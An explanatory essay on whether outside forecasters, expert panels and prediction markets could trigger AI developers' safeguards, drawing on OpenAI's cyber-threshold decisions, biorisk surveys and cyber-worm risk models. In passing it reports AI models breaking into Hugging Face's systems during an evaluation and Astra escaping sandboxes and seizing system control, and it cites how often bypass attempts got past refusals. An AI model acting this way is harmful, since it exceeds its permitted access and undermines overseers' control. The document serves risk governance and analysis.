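# Outside Forecasters, Expert Panels and Prediction Markets as Triggers for AI Safeguards

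## What a safeguard trigger is and who decides it now

A safeguard trigger is a condition in an AI developer's safety policy that, once met, obliges the developer to add a protection, delay a release or stop work. Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish these policies, promising stronger protections once a model can give real help with severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers mostly judge for themselves whether a model meets the condition. Outsiders could take over part of that judgement by making forecasts, whether they are generalists with a proven record, panels of specialists or traders in a prediction market. But they often lack access to the developer's information, and once a major decision depends on a forecast, somebody has a reason to manipulate it.

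### The if-then commitment

Most of these policies rest on what researchers call an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer sets in advance, then the developer must put protections in place. A test determines whether the model has reached the threshold.

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety policy, sets a cybersecurity threshold called High, for example. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results look worrying, slower and more expensive checks can follow, such as hands-on probing by experts. OpenAI may not release a model at High to outside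 users until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The level above High is Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have protections in place earlier than for a High one, during development and whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text did not yet specify these protections, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them.

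Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this design is appealing because it settles who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. The tests work as tripwires rather than forecasts. Using a forecast as the trigger brings back the prediction that the design was meant to avoid, so it needs a good reason.

The written commitments are weaker than the scheme suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In its model, each threshold pairs a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for the safeguards, leaves a margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and commits the company to pause if it cannot meet the safeguard standard.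 The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%. These scores cover only the documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the shared elements. However, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that only eight of twelve policies contain them.

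### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI crossed two of its own cyber thresholds in 2026. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first launch to get that label. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability. The model had reached the mark on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks, which OpenAI regards as necessary but not sufficient for High, so the company could not rule High out and applied the safeguards as a precaution. On two of the three benchmarks, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had placed below High. The two models tied on hacking-contest puzzles, and the new one scored 90% against 87% on flaws in web applications. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded in a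 post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'".

Six months later OpenAI was testing the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated the next day. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring of the model.

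On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, the first model it had rated at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for writing attacks on known software flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

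In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that it had found its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests, declared the threshold crossed and approved its own safeguards, and it named no outside body as a party to the decision. This follows its framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and may act without it, though a board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but is not required to. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, OpenAI described much the same arrangement less precisely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and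 that the board committee oversees them.

In February and again on 7 August, OpenAI acted on the finding that it could not rule something out. It gave no probability, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company meant a 5% chance or a 60% chance, or whether it applied the same threshold both times. Under a forecast-based trigger, the safeguard would be required when the estimated probability of a future event passes a stated figure, before anyone observes the event.

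### Why an earlier and more independent signal would help

Safeguards take time to build. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI described substantial engineering work and "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its staff were moving workloads one at a time into more isolated environments, and a significant number had not yet been moved. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Astra's abilities were not the only reason. OpenAI was also repairing weaknesses exposed in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Still, only 25 days passed between the first warning about Critical and the declaration,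 and OpenAI was defining part of the required security during that time. A credible warning in the spring would have given OpenAI time to do that work before a model needed it.

The other reason is that the people who decide whether a trigger has fired run the company that would bear the loss, such as a delayed product or expensive computers sitting idle. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, without outside verification and enforcement, pressure to keep pace with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint. Company policies also leave room for discretion. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as large as a pause in development. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards, under stated conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones.

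In the Astra case, OpenAI acted twice before it was certain, and at some expense, so the case does not show a company hiding a crossing. Declaring a crossing can even help a company by advertising how strong its model is. But nobody outside OpenAI could check the timing. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on proprietary tests, so third parties can hardly verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

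### Three sources of outside estimates

A superforecaster is a generalist whose probability forecasts have proved accurate in scored tournaments, usually on questions about politics, economics and other public affairs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to the top performers in forecasting contests that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s. Superforecasters qualify by their past scores, so they need not know any virology or computer security.

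Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probability estimates from experts and combining them. It uses domain experts, who specialize in the subject of the question but may have no forecasting record. In the Delphi method, the best-known version, experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The procedure is meant to keep the most senior or most talkative person from deciding the result, which can easily happen when a company asks a few specialists for their opinion.

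A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if some developer announces a Critical cyber model by the end of the year, and it trades at 30 cents. The price can be read as a probability of about 30%. A trader who believes the probability is 40% expects to gain ten cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Forecasting platforms look similar, but they collect and score probability forecasts, usually without trading.

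A common yardstick for all of them is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1, but would have scored 0.01 if it had not happened. A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 10% probability should sometimes happen. If one of ten such events happens, the forecaster's average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. The 10% forecaster is also well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time.

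The Brier score measures how good the forecasts are, but where to put a trigger also depends on how much harm a miss would cause. A developer that had promised to act at 10% would have acted in all ten cases, and nine of them would have been false alarms. Nine false alarms may be acceptable if the tenth case is a cyberattack on hospitals and too many if it is a minor breach.

### What to ask an outsider, and what to do with the answer

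"Is this model dangerous?" runs together four questions that call for different knowledge:

- When will a capability arrive? For example, how likely is it that some model will reach Critical in cybersecurity by the end of next year?
- How much does the capability raise risk? If criminals could use such a model freely, how much more damage would they do than they do now?
- How much do safeguards lower that risk? This concerns the model as the company would actually release it, with refusals, monitoring and limits on access.
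- Has a model crossed the threshold now? The answer is a fact about the present, though an outsider may have to estimate it.

The arrival question is the most familiar kind of forecast, and it will eventually have an answer if someone can define what counts as arrival. If the only evidence is the developer's declaration, forecasters are partly predicting what the company will choose to announce.

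The risk that AI adds is usually hard to measure, because the worst outcomes are rare and nobody can observe the same year without AI. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The added risk is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. An expert panel could estimate each factor. Their own inputs are illustrative guesses, which they would like to see replaced by, among other things, elicited estimates.

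Safeguards are harder to judge from outside, because companies' published figures do not translate directly into risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of defence behind the refusals, so the true figure could be much lower or somewhat higher. Without details of those layers, outsiders have little basis for an estimate.

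Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold now depends mainly on access to the model and to recent evidence about it. When OpenAI raised the alarm on 7 August, its evidence was a few days old and concerned a model the public could not use.

An answer to any of these questions can serve three purposes:

- It can fire the trigger, so that a safeguard falls due, or a release stops, when the estimate passes a set figure.
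- It can oblige the developer to test or prepare earlier, without yet stopping anything.
- It can help to choose in advance which capability level matters, before any model is near it.

A false alarm does the most harm in the first use, where it may halt a training run or a product. If a forecast only obliges the developer to test, a false alarm uses up some staff time and computing power, and the tests show whether the forecast was right. Companies already use their own forecasts in this way. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards to start when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and the company's forecasts can bring a model under formal testing during development. In June 2025 it set out extra safeguards for biology as its models approached the High threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) applies protections before a model reaches the critical levels in its policy, and in April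 2026 it added a new tier of "tracked" levels. Companies could use outside forecasts at the same point without a new kind of rule.

Setting the threshold in advance relies mainly on estimates of added risk. Anterola and colleagues use their cyber calculation only to inform where a threshold should sit, not to decide releases. A mistake at this stage is easier to correct because no product is waiting, but a misplaced threshold will distort the result of every later test that refers to it. Estimates of how well safeguards work matter most after a trigger has fired, when somebody must decide whether the developer may resume or release. OpenAI announced its decision on Astra the same day it declared that the threshold had been crossed.

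## Expert panels on biological risk

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it calls the largest study so far of expert views on how large language models might help someone use a biological weapon. Participants estimated how much certain capabilities would raise the risk, how much safeguards would lower it, and when the capabilities would arrive. They were badly wrong about the timing, and their risk figures are harder to interpret than they look.

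### The 2025 survey

The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. It recruited the experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks in the field. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory biology. The others had expertise in one of the two, and most of the experts held doctorates. The institute chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

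Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They gave a baseline figure, then conditional forecasts of how likely the epidemic would be if something else had happened. Most of these conditions concerned AI. In each of thirteen scenarios, participants assumed that tests in the first quarter of 2026 had shown that AI models had a particular capability.

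The scenario that drew most attention used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and about experiments that have gone wrong. The institute set the scenario's threshold at the top score among five teams of virologists. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which are hard even for specialists. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test measures practical knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through a whole attack. Troubleshooting matters because, as study co-author Seth Donoughe told TIME, safety specialists have long thought terrorist groups would get stuck there.

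The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if models matched the best team on the VCT, and some of the other capabilities produced similar increases. In separate questions, participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. When they assumed 50%, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most capable models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and major economies required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

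| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (baseline) | 0.3% | 300 |
| Models match the best of five teams on the VCT | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 400 |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the specialists'. That is a little surprising, because superforecasters and specialists had disagreed widely about biological risk in an earlier tournament.

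### From a percentage to a trigger

The last column of the table multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths, the smallest epidemic that counts, so the true expected toll would be higher. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used records of past epidemics to estimate that one started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. If the epidemics in the institute's survey averaged 2.5 million deaths, the expected toll would be 7,500 deaths a year in the baseline and 37,500 in the VCT scenario.

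Forecasts like these could make company policies more specific. OpenAI can interpret its promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm in many ways, whereas a forecast-based trigger would set a numerical limit. For example, a developer could promise to add safeguards whenever a panel's median put the yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths above 1%, given what its model can do. Both AI scenarios in the table would then require safeguards, and the 0.4% in the last row would be low enough. With a 2% limit, neither scenario would require them. The survey doesn't help choose between 1% and 2%, because that choice depends on how much delay and cost people will accept to avoid a given number of expected deaths.

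The safeguard estimate also covers more than any one company controls. In the influenza scenario, the full package removes about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But part of the package is a legal duty on DNA companies, and another part would have to apply to every developer of a leading model. A trigger that obliges a single developer to strengthen its own model should not be expected to bring the risk back to 0.4%. Participants also judged safeguards in general terms, and the panel did not examine whether one company's refusals and monitoring work as well as the scenario assumes.

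Nor could the panel establish whether a model had already crossed the line. For that, somebody had to run the test.

### The virology result came five years early

Most participants did not expect AI to outperform the best team on the VCT until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists on the test. Models had probably also met the condition in a second scenario, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The experts had given dates between 2030 and 2040 for most of the capabilities in the survey.

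A company that had planned its safeguards around the panel's date would have started years too late. A sudden change after the survey probably does not explain the error. Donoughe, of SecureBio, was testing AI systems for this capability at the time, TIME reported, but the forecasters did not know this. Both the superforecasters and the biologists got the date wrong, as forecasters have with other measures of AI progress.

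The risk estimates are not necessarily as bad, because they rest on different knowledge. A virologist may understand very well what stops an amateur in the laboratory without knowing how fast language models are improving. But nobody can usefully score the risk estimates. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% gets 0.000225, both almost perfect. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower figure by a ratio of 0.997 to 0.985, so the evidence would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one only after about 190 such years in a row.

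The error over the date would have mattered less if the panel had only chosen the threshold and a test had shown when a model reached it. The median expert's answer would then have made the VCT score a threshold in early 2025, and o3 would have crossed it that April. A company that needs a year to build its safeguards would still have had no warning.

### What a conditional forecast leaves out

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may not measure the effect of the capability alone, because the participants gave conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast estimates the risk given that the capability exists, along with whatever else tends to be true when it does. A causal forecast estimates the risk if someone added the capability and changed nothing else. Statisticians write the first as P(epidemic | capability) and the second as P(epidemic | do(capability)). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting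 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the post that announced the study, describes the rise in causal terms, as how capabilities "would change the risk".

Some invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. If it is fast, there is a 90% chance that models match the virologists by 2026, and if it is slow, a 10% chance. The yearly risk of an epidemic is 1% under fast progress, because of other AI tools, and 0.2% under slow progress. Skill on the virology test makes no difference to it. The conditional forecast is then:

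- with the skill: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.92%
- without it: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.28%

The risk looks more than three times as high in worlds where models have the skill, although the skill does nothing.

The 2025 survey was especially open to this problem because most participants wrongly thought the VCT result was at least five years away. To consider a scenario that placed it in early 2026, they had to imagine much faster AI progress than they expected. They probably also imagined better planning tools, more capable software for designing biological molecules and more people using all of it, and the 1.5% includes any risk they thought those would add. The safeguards estimate has a similar problem. If major economies had passed laws on DNA orders, their governments would probably also be watching more closely for biological attacks in other ways, so part of the fall to 0.4% may reflect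 that monitoring rather than the screening.

A conditional forecast can be a good warning, but it is a much weaker guide to the remedy. If epidemics are more likely in worlds where models pass the test, then passing it is a reason for concern, whatever the mechanism. In the invented example, though, a developer that trained its model to refuse virology questions would pay for a safeguard that did not reduce the risk. A conditional forecast can therefore support a trigger that only requires a company to investigate. A trigger that requires a particular protection also needs some reason to think that the protection interrupts the cause.

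There is also a way to check whether forecasters mean what their conditional answers imply. A consistent forecaster's baseline is an average over worlds with and without the capability:

baseline = *p* × (risk with it) + (1 − *p*) × (risk without it)

where *p* is the chance that it arrives in time. Someone who answers 0.3% and 1.5%, and gives the capability a 5% chance, must think that the risk without it is about 0.24%. Once the capability arrives, that person should move to 1.5%, unless they have learned something else that lowers the figure. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would.

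*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of another panel that provides a rougher check. The institute began the survey after August 2025 in connection with a laboratory trial, when models had already met the VCT condition for months. The 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated the risk for 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, a slightly broader outcome than in the first survey. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first survey's baseline.

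If the 1.5% estimate had correctly predicted how people would react, this figure should have been higher. But the groups consisted of different people, and some may not have known about o3. Developers had also added biological safeguards in the meantime, which the first panel thought would help a great deal. Or the VCT result may have impressed people more as a hypothesis than as a fact. Without answers from the original participants, there is no way to tell what explains the difference, but a fivefold jump that a later panel did not reproduce is a poor basis for a rule that would automatically stop a release.

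The two surveys agree well in one respect. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if a future trial with newer models found that a given share of novices could complete the core laboratory tasks for reconstructing a virus. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded, five times the success rate without AI, and 1.3% if 50% did. The first panel's estimate was 1.25% if half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. The tasks differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that panels answer this sort of question fairly consistently. Parry and colleagues also word their finding more carefully, describing uplift as "associated with" higher risk.

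### Modelling the steps instead

A causal estimate needs an account of how a capability would lead to deaths. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that any claim about AI and biological risk requires a sound model of the threat and a good method for testing it, and judged the studies then available to be immature and often speculative. The 2025 survey gave participants no common model, so each relied on their own, and the median combines estimates based on models that nobody wrote down.

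Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, wrote a model for a single threat, an individual or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the probability that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and the number of people such an epidemic would kill.

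In his main scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make influenza virus from about 1% to 11%, and AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. As a result, the number of people able to carry out such an attack grows from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The risk and death figures come from simulations over wide ranges, so they are lower than the product of his central estimates. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave lower but similar figures, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

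Righetti concludes that this would reach OpenAI's level of severe harm, because 12,000 additional expected deaths are worth roughly $100 billion. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm that might occur, while his figure is a yearly average over many possible outcomes, most of which involve no epidemic.

An advantage of Righetti's model is that critics can see which number to dispute. The least certain is the share of people who would attempt an attack. For biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, his range runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year, a factor of one hundred. Public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving ricin, a plant poison, while some specialists he interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Virologists have no special knowledge of how many people would try, but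 government agencies may have some, which Righetti suggests could narrow the range. His scenario also doubles the rate of attempts among people without a biology doctorate, because he reasons that people try more often when they are more likely to succeed. Part of the increase in risk therefore comes from an assumption about motives that no test of an AI model could confirm.

His results are also not an independent check on the institute's survey, because he added some of his own questions to it and used the answers as one of several sources. He gave the survey little weight where he thought it was unreliable.

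### Who answered, and how far apart they were

The published criticism of the 2025 study concerns its participants. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and 46 finished, a response rate of 3%. The invitation said to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Biologists willing to spend that long on a survey about AI and epidemics probably worry about the subject more than those who decline, which would push the expert figures up. The post concludes that the results should hardly change anyone's mind.

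That goes too far, since the superforecasters qualified in a different way and gave similar answers. But they also chose to take part, and few of them can judge the biology, so their agreement is only modest reassurance. A 3% response rate would be a serious defect in a panel whose median decides whether a product ships. A company that disliked the result could argue, with some justification, that it came from the worried minority.

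Small panels are another problem. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the biological part of the institute's 2022 tournament on extinction and other catastrophic risks. Biological risk experts gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.8%. For human extinction, they gave 1% and 0.01% respectively. But only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey that produced these figures, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who already studied extinction risks. Williams suggested that future surveys ask for forecasts conditional on particular policies, as the 2025 study then did.

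The post favors a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity specialists took part. Respondents were significantly concerned about engineered pathogens and slightly more concerned about natural ones. The response rate is much higher, but the survey measured levels of concern, which cannot be compared with a trigger stated as a probability.

Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. One question Righetti analysed was whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic if someone released it. The answers of both experts and superforecasters formed two clusters, although some participants had misread the question. A median that falls between two clusters is an estimate that hardly anyone gave.

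In the later panel of 77, the middle half of the baseline estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. With a trigger at 1%, a rule based on the median would not have fired, while a rule based on the upper quartile would have fired even with no new AI capability assumed. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. The range had narrowed considerably, and the median among those 65 had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues take the narrower range as a sign of growing consensus. Panellists may also have moved towards the group, and the survey cannot separate these explanations because they saw the trial results and the forecasts together.

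## Expert panels and risk models on cyber risk

Unlike a panel on biological weapons, a panel on cyber risk can draw on a long record of real attacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI combined that record with a simple model and a small survey, run with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. They estimated how much damage computer worm attacks would do if AI made them easier. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed approach from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In this approach, experts estimate how likely an attacker is to get through each step of an attack, given an AI model's score on a test.

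### What past attacks can tell a panel

Cyberattacks are common because most attackers want money and can try again after a failure. Security companies investigate them, and copies of the malicious code survive. Murray and colleagues point to an analysis of more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI. Biological attacks, by contrast, are so rare that, as Murray and colleagues note, the record does little more than set an upper bound on the risk. A biology panel therefore has to guess how many people would attempt an attack, as Righetti did with a range whose upper end was one hundred times its lower end.

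Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Worms are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Their dataset covers 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, four of which damaged data in this way. Until about 2005, many of the attackers seem to have been individual hackers. Then Microsoft began regular security updates and filtered email better, and such attacks became much rarer. The dataset has only two such attacks after 2009, both in 2017: WannaCry, which North Korea released, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine.

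Both worms used exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. The US National Security Agency had written them, and an anonymous group leaked them in April 2017. The agency had reportedly needed nearly a year to develop the main exploit, but both attacks came within about two months of the leak. The paper concludes that the hardest part of a destructive worm to make is an "elite exploit", defined as one that needs no action from the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's powers, and works on over 10 million systems.

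The leak is weaker evidence about amateurs. It made the same code available to every hacker, and no individual released a major worm with it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that such a worm would have worked for only about three months, until users had installed the updates. Individuals may have found the remaining work too hard, or they may have run out of time.

Losses are much harder to establish than the number of attacks. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for a single worm ran from $500 million to $30 billion. For NotPetya, the paper identifies only one study with a published method. That study adds the reported losses of eight companies to lost revenue further down their supply chains, for a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim gives $2.6 billion. The paper's final estimates are about $10 billion for NotPetya and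 $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry. With two such worms between 2009 and 2025, the chance of one in a given year was about 13%, and the average cost was on the order of $1 billion a year.

There is little data on cyber losses at the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. One worm has caused about $10 billion in damage, and none has come near $100 billion. The estimate of the most damage a worm could plausibly do today, roughly $150 billion, relies on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

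### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes by their resources, from hobbyists with up to $1,000 to spend to states with a thousand specialists. For each class *i* they estimate two probabilities. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker in the class could make a destructive worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a worm if able to. Then:

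*p*ᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

P(at least one worm) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

expected damage = P(at least one worm) × damage per worm

Each (1 − *p*ᵢ) is the chance that a class does not attack, so their product is the chance that no class does. Adding the *p*ᵢ would double-count years in which two classes attack. The calculation stops at the first major worm because that attack could lead to better security or to copycats.

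The authors' central estimates, before any further progress in AI, work out as follows:

| Attacker | Can build the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of a worm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State-level team of 100, such as North Korea's | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
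| State-level team of 1,000, such as Russia's | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The chance of at least one worm in a year is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.9992 × 0.9868 × 0.9715), or about 4.2%. At $10 billion per worm, the expected damage is about $420 million a year, and at $150 billion, about $6.3 billion. The published results come from simulations over ranges of values, so they differ somewhat from this simple calculation.

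Halstead and Righetti then suppose that a study at the end of 2025 finds that, with AI's help, 25% of moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They call this result Elite Exploit Uplift and assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. In the table, raising the lone professional's exploit figure from 0.1% to 25% lifts that row to 1.7% and the total to 5.8%. AI that good would presumably help stronger attackers too. If the teams of 10 and of 100 were certain to build the exploit, the total would reach 9.5%. From their full estimates, they conclude that the uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage, with wide ranges around those figures.

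The formula probably understates the risk from individual hackers. It treats a class of hackers as one attacker who either can or cannot make a worm, though in reality a few members can and most cannot. If professional hackers decide independently, an 85% chance that at least one is willing corresponds to an average of about 1.9 willing hackers. If 2% of professional hackers can make the worm (25% × 8%), the chance that at least one willing hacker can make it is about 3.7%, more than twice the formula's 1.7%. The paper acknowledges that, in retrospect, a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been preferable.

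### What the panel answered

GovAI invited 33 people to the survey. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts took part. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts answered again, this time about capability and willingness alone. Participants received about $700 on average. The response rate was far higher than the 3% in the biology survey, but GovAI picked the experts because they were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

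In the summer of 2025, respondents also estimated the total risk for 2026 without using the model. The median answers are below. The baseline probabilities follow from the reported ratios of 3.5 for experts and 3 for superforecasters.

| Median forecast for 2026 | No further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | about 12% | 41% |
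| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards once the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm passed 10%. The median expert forecast would have required them before AI improved, and the median superforecaster forecast only after the uplift. With a 20% threshold, the expert forecast would require safeguards only after the uplift, and the superforecaster forecast would never require them. The choice of panel members would matter about as much as the AI result. The two groups agree much more closely on the relative increase, since both expected the risk to at least triple. A trigger based on that increase would depend less on who answered, but it would treat the tripling of a tiny risk like the tripling of a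 large one.

These probabilities are easier to check than the biological ones. If hackers had the capability, six consecutive years without a $10 billion worm would favour the experts' lower figure over their higher one by more than ten to one. Reaching ten to one would take about 21 years with the superforecasters' figures and about 190 years with the biology panel's.

The damage figures are less convincing, and the authors find the baselines implausible. Damage of $10 billion to $15 billion a year is about ten times what the record suggests. Smaller attacks could in theory make up the difference, but worms spread exponentially, so the authors expect the few largest to cause most of the damage.

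The question format may have contributed. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the survey team multiplied each probability by a damage figure and added the results. The median superforecaster gave 0.1% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If $3 trillion represents that range, this answer alone adds $3 billion a year, although the range starts far above the paper's rough ceiling of $150 billion for a worm. An answer of 0.01% would have added only $300 million, and few people can reliably tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Respondents could correct the calculated totals, and the table gives the figures they confirmed.

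### Release policies

Respondents also compared unrestricted release with two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and defends it against attempts to bypass the refusals. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get the full version four months before everyone can download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would lower the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

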